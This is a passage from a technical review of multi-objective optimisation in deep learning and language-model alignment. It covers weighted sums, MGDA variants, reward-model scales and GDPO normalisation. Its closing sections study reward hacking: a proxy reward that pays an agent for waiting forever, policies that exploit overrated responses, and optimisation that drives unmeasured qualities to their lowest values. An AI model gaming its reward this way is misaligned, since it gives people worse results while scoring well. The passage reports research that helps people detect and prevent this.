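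Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights as well. They trained networks to translate from English into two languages, keeping the networks small so that the tasks would compete. The share of training examples in each language served as its weight. For each language pair they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine weightings and six learning rates. With French and Chinese, the results of every special optimiser lay on the front formed by these models. Most of the optimisers' weights hardly changed during training, so they behaved much like fixed weighted sums.

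Pairing French with Romanian gave a different result, because French had 41 million training examples and Romanian only 610,000. Improving one language still worsened the other on training data, but on test data a weight split of roughly 30 to 70 was best for both. The special optimisers stayed close to equal weights, and the models trained with them translated new sentences noticeably worse.

Xin and colleagues also found that the extra computation was better used on a deeper network. Calculating separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network with four times as many layers, trained on a weighted sum, ran at about the same reduced speed and improved the whole front.

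Poor tuning may explain much of the earlier disagreement. Published error rates on CelebA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA and from 8.71% to 9.99% for weighted sums. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the weighted sum had an error of 8.73% on validation data and 9.23% on test data, while MGDA had an error of 9.53% on test data. The gap between the weighted sum's validation and test errors was therefore larger than the gap between the two methods on test data, and many earlier papers had reported only validation results. The choice of which three learning rates to try also changed results six to seven times as much as the random seed did, so repeating runs with new seeds can greatly understate the uncertainty.

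On Cityscapes, where a network labels the parts of a street scene and estimates their distance, the labelling loss is about ten times the distance loss. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, but Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs came from giving labelling a weight below 0.2. The disagreement may come from how they picked models. Kurin and colleagues picked the best point in training separately for each measure, so one method's reported scores can come from different versions of the network. This treats all optimisers alike, but it can hide a trade-off that would appear in a single network.

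Finding good weights still takes a lot of computation. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies in which weighted sums matched or beat specialised optimisers, and treats the search for good weights as the main open problem. It proposes finding them within a single training run, guided by measurements that those optimisers use.

### What a narrow network can't balance

Xin and colleagues asked whether weighted sums can reach the whole front when networks are not convex. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) answered this for two-layer linear networks in which $k$ tasks share $q$ hidden units. If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can fit every task as well as any linear model can. The front is then a single point, which any positive weights reach. If $q$ is smaller, the tasks compete for the hidden units.

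Suppose there is only one hidden unit. Let $y_i$ be the vector of the best linear predictions for task $i$. The hidden unit picks out one direction $s$ of length 1, and the network's score on the task, where higher is better, is

$$\langle y_i, s \rangle^2.$$

Squaring removes the sign, so a direction that fits a task's predictions gets the same score as one that fits their opposite. Hu and colleagues prove that the attainable scores form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, one for each combination of signs, counting each combination and its opposite as one. Where two surfaces meet, there can be a valley containing Pareto optimal points that no weighted sum selects.

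Suppose there are three tasks, each $y_i$ has length 1, and each pair has a correlation of −0.25. Equal weights select networks with a total score of 1.25, whose scores on the three tasks range from about (0.63, 0.63, 0) to (0.83, 0.21, 0.21). A balanced network scores 0.36 on every task, and no other network dominates it. But like C in the three-option example, no weights select it, because its weighted average is 0.36 for any weights that add up to 1, and some other network always reaches at least 0.42. Randomising also dominates it, since choosing equally among three networks that each serve a different pair of tasks scores 0.42 on every task on average. Hu and colleagues recommend randomising as a remedy.

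Weighted sums reach the whole front if we can reverse the signs of some $y_i$ so that no two of them are negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, but it is impossible with three if the product of the three correlations is negative, as in the example, because reversing one vector changes the signs of two correlations and leaves the sign of the product unchanged. For randomly chosen tasks, the chance that the condition holds falls exponentially with the square of the number of tasks. Hu and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary for one hidden unit, under mild technical assumptions, and prove a similar result for $k-1$ units. They expect the same for numbers of units in between but have no proof.

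In one experiment, 100,000 networks with a single hidden unit were trained to predict three torques of a robot arm, each with different random weights on the three tasks. The results clustered where one or two tasks did well and the rest did badly. MGDA and Sener and Koltun's faster version of it each found a balanced solution in the middle of the Pareto front.

The theorem shows that tuning the weights isn't always enough. It has little bearing on the 2022 experiments, and Hu and colleagues write that they don't aim to refute Xin and colleagues' findings. The translation and Cityscapes experiments each had two tasks, and with two tasks even a narrow linear network causes no problem. CelebA has 40 tasks, but Kurin and colleagues' network was large enough to fit nearly all of them on the training data. In networks with non-linear layers, the front may have non-convex parts that nobody has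 identified. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) therefore uses smooth Chebyshev scalarisation as well as weighted sums, because smooth Chebyshev can reach the non-convex parts of a front if the optimiser can find them.

### When one objective falls as the others rise

Language models raise the same question under less favourable conditions. Reinforcement learning estimates gradients from sampled responses, which makes them noisier, and training usually stops long before the loss settles. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine existing algorithms in this setting. Five combine the rewards:

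- a weighted sum with fixed weights
- a Lagrangian method that adjusts multipliers
- smooth Chebyshev scalarisation
- PAMA, which applies the minimum-norm idea to rewards instead of gradients
- the dynamic reward weighting of Lu, Wang and colleagues, which also has a hypervolume-guided version

The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, come from multi-task learning and combine gradients or losses.

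The main test used mathematics problems from MATH-500, with rewards between 0 and 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Lu and Jiang count a run as showing *cross-objective interference* if one objective falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range while another improves. They trained three small models with each of the nine algorithms and with their own method, COVER. Interference occurred in 18 of the 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. On Qwen3-1.7B it occurred in only one of ten runs, the one with fixed weights. Accuracy fell on every model with seven or eight billion parameters except Qwen3-8B.

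The same thing happened on other tasks. When a Qwen2.5 model learned to write short programs, the share that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42%, and the average length fell from 73 tokens to 19. In news summarisation, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their faithfulness score rose because such short summaries have little room for errors, but they covered almost none of the article.

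To check that combining the objectives was responsible, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, down 0.059 from its peak. When all three rewards had equal weights, the final accuracy was 0.359, down 0.141 from its peak.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain interference by looking at one small training step. Let $s(x,y)$ be the combined score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. An ideal step raises the average score while paying a KL penalty of strength $1/\eta$ for moving away from the current policy $p$. By the same formula as for a fixed reference policy, the new policy is proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta s(x,y)}$. Differentiating the average of reward $r_m$ at $\eta = 0$ gives

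$$\text{change in } r_m = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}_y(r_m, s)\bigr] + O(\eta^2).$$

A small step improves an objective if the model's current responses with higher combined scores also tend to score higher on that objective. For a weighted sum with weights $\lambda_j$, the covariance between the reward $r_m$ and the combined score is $\sum_j \lambda_j \operatorname{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$. Objective $m$ falls when its negative covariances with the other objectives outweigh its own variance term, $\lambda_m \operatorname{Var}(r_m)$. The prediction can change during training because the covariance depends on which responses the model currently gives.

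Lu and Jiang illustrate this with a model that gives only two responses, one good and one bad for objective $m$. If $p$ is the probability of the bad one, the covariance is

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}}),$$

and each step adds $\eta\,(s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{good}})$ to the log-odds of the bad response. Suppose the good response is correct but long, with scores of 1 for accuracy, 0.2 for conciseness and 0.5 for clarity. The bad one is wrong but short and tidy, with scores of 0, 0.9 and 1. Under equal weights, the good response scores 0.57 and the bad one 0.63, so the covariance with accuracy is negative. With $\eta = 1$, a model that starts by giving each half the time gives the wrong answer 90% of the time after 33 steps. The optimiser is doing exactly what the weights require. If the weight on accuracy were above 0.375, with the rest split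 equally, the same steps would favour the correct answer.

The experiments only partly support the law. On a test of following instructions, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score for 42% of training prompts, far more than any other objective, and ended slightly below its starting value. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 although almost no prompts had a negative covariance. The law also did not predict the collapse in summarisation.

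Lu and Jiang attribute these failures to the law describing only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, because a series of small steps that each raise accuracy can't lower it overall. At least one of the law's assumptions must fail. For instance, the law treats each prompt separately, whereas changing a real network's parameters affects its answers to every prompt. Actual steps are also not infinitely small, and accuracy on test problems need not rise with accuracy in training.

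To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang look for conditions under which training can't stall. If $V$ is the average combined score and $V^*$ its maximum, they want a positive number $\mu$ with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V),$$

so that the gradient is large whenever there is much left to gain. They prove that such a $\mu$ exists under several assumptions, and that it is larger when the model already gives the best response often. In the two-response example, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is proportional to $p(1-p)$. It is 250 times smaller when the model gives the better response once in a thousand tries than when it gives it half the time. Qwen3 may therefore interfere less because it starts with more answers that are correct, short and clear all at once, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

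### Raising the weight when an objective stops gaining

COVER adjusts the weights of a weighted sum using the covariance. For each objective, it tracks a running average $\bar c_m$ of the covariance between that reward and the weight that the training update gives to each response. The developer sets a target $c_m^*$, and after each step the algorithm updates

$$\log \lambda_m \leftarrow \log \lambda_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m).$$

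The weight rises while the covariance is below the target and otherwise stays the same. Unlike MGDA, COVER does not need a separate gradient for each objective.

The table gives Lu and Jiang's results for different accuracy targets on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. A target of zero is the same as a fixed weighted sum, and the drop is the difference between peak and final accuracy.

| Accuracy target | Final accuracy | Drop from peak |
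|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weights) | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0.15 | 0.351 | 0.165 |
| 0.20 | 0.389 | 0.128 |
| 0.30 | 0.383 | 0.117 |
| 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.101 |

With three runs per target, the improvements at 0.40 are between two and three standard errors, but conciseness falls from 0.959 to 0.859. On the programming task, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, again with longer output. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarisation, and on a model with seven billion parameters only one of the targets reliably helped.

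The covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16. It never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so with those targets COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. With a target of 0.40, that weight grew to 74% of the total. In the most successful setting, the algorithm therefore worked mainly as a schedule for increasing the weight on accuracy. The table compares COVER with equal weights, but a fixed weighted sum with about three quarters of the weight on accuracy would be a harder test of whether the covariance signal itself adds anything.

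### Descendants of multiple-gradient descent

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted MGDA to language models in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO). MGDA's minimum-norm rule gives the most influence to tasks with short gradients, which are often those that need the least improvement. GAPO divides each gradient by its length before applying this rule. They trained Mistral-7B with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, using only the gradients of the last layer to save memory. Ordinary MGDA reached 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, and GAPO reached 7.48 and 7.92.

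A second version, P-GAPO, adds up the unit-length gradients using weights chosen by the user. Li and colleagues compared it with weighted sums of the rewards at four weight settings. It did better in most cases when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. But with unequal weights, the method has no stationary point in the middle of the front, because the two gradients there point in opposite directions and don't fully cancel. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, give a step of length 0.2 towards the second objective. With exact gradients, the policy would keep moving until it reached the second objective's optimum, so the trade-off a user gets depends on when training stops.

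*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The method divides each gradient by its loss, calculates the minimum-norm weights from the results, and applies those weights to the original gradients. This favours objectives that still seem far from their optimum. It also gives up MGDA's guarantee, because when the losses are very different, weights calculated from the rescaled gradients can produce a step that raises one of the losses.

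They trained two small models on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and had GPT-4o compare the responses with high-quality ones. For the larger model, with 2.6 billion parameters, the method raised the overall net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 points over the starting model. Its lead over equal weights on the four separate objectives was only 0.3 to 0.7 points, and the significance tests compared the method with the starting model, not with equal weights. These results are weak evidence for their suggestion that the method gets closer to the Pareto front than equal weights do.

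### The front, the weights or the training?

A trained model may balance its objectives badly because the Pareto front is non-convex near the desired trade-off, because the weights favour the wrong point on the front, or because training stopped before reaching the front. Changing the weights fixes only the second problem. Switching to Chebyshev scalarisation may not fix poorly chosen weights or incomplete training.

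Vári-Kakas and colleagues constructed a problem whose only difficulty is in training. Two losses, both functions of the same two parameters, share a minimum, so the Pareto front is a single point and any positive weights select it. One loss is much steeper than the other. From the same start, training with equal weights takes 1,201 steps to get close to the minimum, and their own method takes 265. Ordinary MGDA never gets close, because it gives almost all the weight to the steep loss once that loss is nearly minimised. Someone who stopped after 500 steps could easily mistake the slow progress under equal weights for a conflict between the objectives.

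Dominance can help explain why two trained models differ. If one model dominates another of the same kind, better training could improve the second without making it worse on any objective. The models may just represent different weights if neither dominates. In Lu and Jiang's main comparison, neither model dominates on accuracy and conciseness, since COVER's model is more accurate but less concise than the one with fixed weights. In a comparison of single runs, smooth Chebyshev scalarisation and the Lagrangian method ended with slightly higher accuracy than COVER, but their responses were three to four times as long.

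Other results in the same paper suggest that training is the cause. MGDA should never make an objective worse if its gradients are exact and its steps are small, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B its accuracy fell 0.42 below its peak, the largest fall of any method. Accuracy also fell by 0.059 when it was the only objective. That fall must come from training, because with one objective there are no weights to set wrongly and no Pareto front that could be non-convex.

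A dent in the front is harder to demonstrate in a language model. P-GAPO's advantage at balanced weights could come from a dent, but it could also arise because the two reward models score on different scales, so that the same weights mean different things in the two methods. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to sweep fixed weights as thoroughly as Xin and colleagues did with their 54 translation models, and then find a balanced model that none of those weights can match.

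## What do weights mean when the objectives are learned reward functions?

Reward models learn from comparisons, which leave part of the scoring open. Two models can therefore give very different numbers to the same difference in quality. The formula that turns a difference in scores into a predicted preference is the Bradley–Terry model. In the standard method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the developer trains a network to minimise the average of

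$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

over pairs of responses to a prompt $x$ where people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$.

### What comparisons determine

Adding any number $C(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$ leaves every predicted preference between them unchanged, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves. One model might score answers to a chemistry question between 5 and 7 and answers to a cooking question between −3 and −1. Another might swap these ranges and fit the data equally well. Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another, leaving a single free constant for the whole model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical obstacle to such comparisons, but annotators usually see two answers to the same prompt.

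The scale of a learned reward depends on how consistently people judge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates noisier annotators by dividing every score difference by a temperature. Doubling the temperature halves the differences, so annotators who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time now do so only 75% of the time. A reward model trained on the noisier labels learns differences half as large for the same responses.

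Suppose the harmlessness scores of A (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4) are halved, so B becomes (0, 5) and C becomes (4, 2). With equal weights, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gave A and B 42% of the time each before the change. Afterwards it gives A 82% of the time, C 11% and B 7%, even though the developer's weights and people's opinions of how much harmlessness matters haven't changed.

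For large score differences, the scale depends on very rare disagreements. A ten-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 99.995% of the time, and a five-point lead predicts 99.3%. Few datasets have enough comparisons of similar pairs to distinguish these rates. If annotators agree on every pair and the model ranks them all correctly, doubling its scores always lowers the loss. The scale then depends on when training stops and on settings unrelated to the objective.

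The Bradley–Terry model has a definite scale only because it assumes a fixed amount of noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise vary between responses, and proves that comparisons then determine neither the level of the scores nor their common scale. It proposes also collecting labels on whether a single response clears each of two fixed thresholds, which determine both the level and the scale. If the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent", and 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, its mean score is about 1 and the standard deviation of the noise is about 1. But the developer still has to decide whether the step from acceptable to excellent is worth as much for humour as for harmlessness.

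### What each method needs from a reward

Offsets don't change which policy maximises a weighted sum. They add the same constant to the average score of every policy, so the Pareto front moves without changing shape. They also cancel in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, because every response to a prompt gets the same extra factor.

Offsets do matter to a rule that compares scores on different objectives. Suppose A scores (10, 0), B (0, 10) and C (4, 4), with harmlessness second. A rule that picks the response whose lower score is highest picks C. Adding 8 to every harmlessness score gives A (10, 8), B (0, 18) and C (4, 12), and the rule now picks A, although both sets of scores predict the same human preferences.

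Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, face this problem because they combine rewards with the formula

$$\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i^p\Bigr)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

which gives more influence to low scores as $p$ falls. The formula needs positive rewards, so they assume that a known baseline policy has an average score of $C$ on every objective. The choice of $C$ can change the winner. When the $\alpha_i$ are equal and $p$ approaches 0, the formula ranks responses by the product of their scores, as hypervolume does for single solutions. Adding a constant to every score then works like moving the reference point, and any constant above 8 makes option A beat option C.

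| Method | Adding a constant to one reward | Rescaling one reward | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No effect | Same as changing its weight | Comparable scales |
| Epsilon-constraint | Can change which policies qualify, unless the level moves too | No effect if the level changes with it | A meaningful minimum level |
| Chebyshev | Changes the shortfalls, unless the ideal point moves too | Same as changing its weight | A meaningful ceiling and comparable scales |
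| Hypervolume | Can change the ranking of sets, unless the reference point moves too | No effect on the ranking if the reference point changes with it | A meaningful poor level |
| Strict order | No effect | No effect | Exact ties |

A developer can often make a level meaningful by defining it relative to a policy. For example, they can require average harmlessness to be at least as high as the starting model's. Changing the offsets doesn't affect this requirement, because it shifts both averages equally. This doesn't work for a limit on individual responses, which needs a separate level for every prompt. A ceiling is harder to find because learned scores have no natural maximum, and the highest score that training can reach may belong to a response that people would dislike.

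### Choosing weights by their results

A developer can estimate weights from people's choices between whole responses. If $d$ is the list of score differences between two responses, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models the probability that a person chooses the first as $\sigma(w \cdot d / \tau)$, where $\tau$ measures how random that person's choices are. Multiplying $w$ and $\tau$ by the same number leaves this probability unchanged, so the method requires the weights to add up to 1. If someone is equally likely to choose a response that is two points more helpful or one that is one point more harmless, the weights are 1/3 on helpfulness and 2/3 on harmlessness. These weights also correct for the difference in scale between the two reward models, so they are valid only for those models.

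Users can also choose between finished policies by comparing their responses, without having to interpret weights. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, warn that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get the intended behaviour from weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Their algorithm, PALM, builds a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every choice of weights. It lays a grid over the possible weights, trains a policy only where the existing ones might not be good enough, and then removes redundant policies. Rescaling a reward is equivalent to changing the weights, so a set that covers all weights also covers all scales, although the size of the permitted error changes.

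### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO, the training algorithm that rates each answer against others to the same prompt, usually adds up the rewards before it normalises them. The reward with the larger spread then largely determines the ratings. Suppose four answers have the scores below, measured from the group's average for each reward. The two rewards have standard deviations of 5 and 0.5.

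| Answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.5 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | −5 | −0.5 | −1.09 | −2 |

Reward 1 accounts for 99% of the variance of the plain sum. Answer 2 gets almost as much credit as answer 1, although it does badly on reward 2. Normalising each reward before summing makes both count equally, so good performance on one exactly offsets bad performance on the other.

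Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose this second procedure. For reward $k$ and answer $j$, they compute

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over answers to the same prompt. They then normalise $A^{(j)}$ again over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, uses GDPO because high-variance rewards can otherwise dominate the sum.

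Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO because GRPO loses information in a related way. With two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, total scores of 0 and 1 give the same normalised values under GRPO as total scores of 0 and 2. Under GDPO, an answer that earns both rewards gets twice as strong a signal as one that earns a single reward, before the normalisation over the batch. Adding the rewards before normalising them can also make a weight irrelevant. If every answer to a question is wrong, the answers differ only in the other reward, such as length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on length.

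The first test of GDPO was on tool calling, where a model has to call external programs in a prescribed format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO, and correct formatting was 82.2% and 81.6%, respectively.

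In the mathematics experiments, models received one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so their ranges were equal, but models learned to give short answers much more easily than correct ones. A model with seven billion parameters reached 53.1% accuracy with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The difference is equivalent to less than one problem on the 30-problem 2024 test, and both results were below the model's 55.4% before this training. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong answers with either method, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

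Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect. Separate normalisation gives the rewards a common scale, but the scale alone doesn't determine how quickly a model improves on each.

Separate normalisation can amplify noise in learned rewards. One point of reward $k$ has an effective weight of $w_k/\operatorname{std}(r_k)$, which changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the answers to a question about cake recipes have harmlessness scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 2.01. These differences are probably noise, but normalisation turns them into −1, 1, −1 and 1, as strong a signal as the difference between a dangerous answer and a safe one on another prompt. A yes-or-no reward rarely causes this problem because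 equally harmless answers usually get the same score. With learned scores, a developer could use one standard deviation for the whole dataset, but each reward would then have less influence on prompts where it varies little.

### A sum that behaves like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change the shape of each reward as well as its level. They call a response "good" on an objective if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, the reference can be a standard refusal such as "I can't answer that". Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response $y$ is good on objective $i$ is $\sigma(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x))$. The unknown offset cancels because both scores contain it.

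Suppose the goal is a policy that favours responses in proportion to their chance of being good on every objective. It should make $\pi(y \mid x)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{all good})^{1/\beta}$. Training with reward $u$ under a KL penalty makes it proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{u/\beta}$, so the right reward is $u = \log P(\text{all good})$. If the judgements on the objectives are independent for a given response, their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add up:

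$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\bigl(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr).$$

In Wang and colleagues' example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two objectives, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. A plain sum of the learned scores is 4.39 for both. The log-sigmoid sum favours the first response because, if the judgements are independent, its chance of being good on both objectives is 81%, about 1.8 times the second's 45%. The first response stays ahead however the judgements depend on each other, since its chance lies between 80% and 90% and the second's between 44% and 45%. Dependence matters more for a response with a 50% chance on each objective, whose chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 50%.

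The slope of $\log \sigma(z)$ is $1 - \sigma(z)$, so an objective loses influence as a response gets better on it. For the response with chances of 45% and 99%, a small increase in $z$ on the weaker objective counts 55 times as much as the same increase on the stronger one. The transformation also gives a single reward diminishing returns. With $\beta = 1$, raising the chance of being good from 99% to 99.9% makes a response ten times as likely under the raw reward but only about 1% more likely after the transformation.

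The reference scores partly take over the role of weights. If both references are 3 in the three-option example, C scores −0.63 and A and B each score −3.05, so the sum selects C, which no weighted sum of the original scores selects. If both are 10, C scores −12.0 and A and B each score −10.7. All the original scores are then at or below the reference, where the transformation is nearly linear and the result resembles a plain sum. If the reference for one objective is too low, that objective stops mattering too early.

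Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared their log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weighted sums and counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both objectives. A larger reward model, trained on the same human judgements, scored the responses. The log-sigmoid sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. It also won more often when they only picked the best of several sampled responses, which suggests that the advantage doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

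The comparison somewhat favours their method, because a win required success on both objectives, which is what the log-sigmoid sum optimises. A developer who would trade some harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness might judge the results differently. When they tested the method's parts separately on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score alone made no difference. Taking the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made the results worse, as one would expect given the arbitrary offsets.

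The log-sigmoid doesn't remove the effect of annotator noise. If harmlessness judgements are noisier than helpfulness judgements, the same improvement in quality still raises the probability of "good" by different amounts for the two objectives.

### How much can a small error cost?

Suppose the developer has dealt with scales and offsets, and every learned average score $\hat f_i(\pi)$ is within $e$ of the true one, $f_i(\pi)$, for every policy that training could produce. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum is also off by at most $e$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the best learned sum and $\pi^*$ the one with the best true sum. Then

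$$w \cdot f(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; w \cdot \hat f(\hat\pi) - e \;\ge\; w \cdot \hat f(\pi^*) - e \;\ge\; w \cdot f(\pi^*) - 2e.$$

The first and last steps use the error limit, and the middle step uses the fact that $\hat\pi$ is best on the learned scores. So the developer loses at most $2e$ in true weighted value, however many objectives there are. A KL penalty doesn't change the result because the developer can calculate it without a reward model. The argument also works for Chebyshev scalarisation with a fixed ideal point and no weight above 1, because the largest weighted shortfall then also has an error of at most $e$.

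Dominance has no such guarantee. Suppose policy P truly scores (5, 5) and policy Q truly scores (5.1, 9), so Q dominates P. With errors of at most 0.1, the learned scores could be (5.1, 5) for P and (5, 9) for Q. Neither policy then dominates the other, so P is on the learned front even though it is truly 4 points worse on the second objective and no better on the first. P would have the higher learned weighted sum only if the first objective had more than about 97.5% of the weight, and P's true weighted sum would then be less than 0.2 below Q's, as the bound requires.

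In general, if P is on the learned front, then for any rival there is at least one objective on which the rival beats P by at most $2e$, but it may beat P by any amount on the others. A plot of a learned front can therefore include some very poor trade-offs. The bound doesn't protect a developer who picks a point from the plot without a weighted sum in mind, or one who uses strict priority.

Small errors in a learned reward can add up over long tasks. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies proxy rewards that give a little credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the learned reward also gives 5 points per step for waiting at a halfway point, an error of only 5% of the reward for the goal, then waiting forever earns about 50 times more learned reward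 per step while achieving nothing. The bound still holds for the average reward per step, but it allows a loss of up to 10 points when the best possible average is 0.1.

### Why strong optimisation finds the errors

The bound assumes that errors are small for every policy, but tests of a reward model usually measure the average error on responses like those in its training data. Suppose one in a thousand responses from the reference policy is scored 20 points too high, and all the others have equal and correct scores. The average error is only 0.02, and a check of 100 responses would probably miss the overrated one. The best policy gives that response 5% of the time with $\beta = 5$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 2$, which raises the average error to about 19.

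*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) attributes such cases to the limited size of preference datasets, which can lead the reward model to overrate some responses that people dislike. Using several rewards can dilute an error that affects only one of them. If the developer splits the weight equally between two reward models and only one overrates the response, the error adds 10 points to the combined reward instead of 20. With $\beta = 2$, the policy then gives the response 13% of the time, but halving $\beta$ returns this to 96%.

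Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect for a single reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models on its labels. Because the gold-standard score defined true performance in this setup, they could see when it stopped improving as the learned score rose.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, extended the question to two rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they used an evaluation score that averaged several other automatic measures of text quality and diversity.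 When they trained on either reward alone, this score rose and then fell. They call the turning point the reward's *proxy point*.

The best pair of reward levels differed from the two proxy points found separately, because the two rewards are correlated and training on one also changes the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore estimated the best pair jointly and used it as a target. Their most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding both rewards at their targets. It adjusted a multiplier for each reward. The multiplier could become negative, which pushed the reward back down if it exceeded its target.

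This constrained method ended with a higher evaluation score than a weighted sum with fixed weights, which were the best from ten earlier runs. Finding the targets also took ten runs. Results were worse with targets 10% higher or lower, and with the separately estimated proxy points as targets. The constrained method was also more stable than fixed weights when training lasted three times as long.

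The experiment is small, with an old model, one dataset and no human ratings. The method also needs access to the true measure, or a good substitute, to find the targets. But if the same pattern occurs elsewhere, it undermines dominance as well as weights, because beyond the proxy points a policy can score higher on every learned reward and still be worse. The interference that Lu and Jiang measured was visible in the accuracy scores, which fell as other rewards rose, but overoptimisation may not show up in any of the learned scores.

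*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that aggressively optimising an imperfect reward harms true quality once the policy has moved far from its starting point. It finds the same problem in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Its suggested remedies include stopping early, capping rewards and penalising distance from the reference policy more strongly.

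### Objectives nobody measured

A quality without a reward model effectively has a weight of zero, whatever the other weights are. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens when a system optimises only some of the attributes people care about and all of them compete for limited resources. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to improve a measured attribute. The proof covers every score that strictly increases with each measured attribute, including weighted sums with any positive weights.

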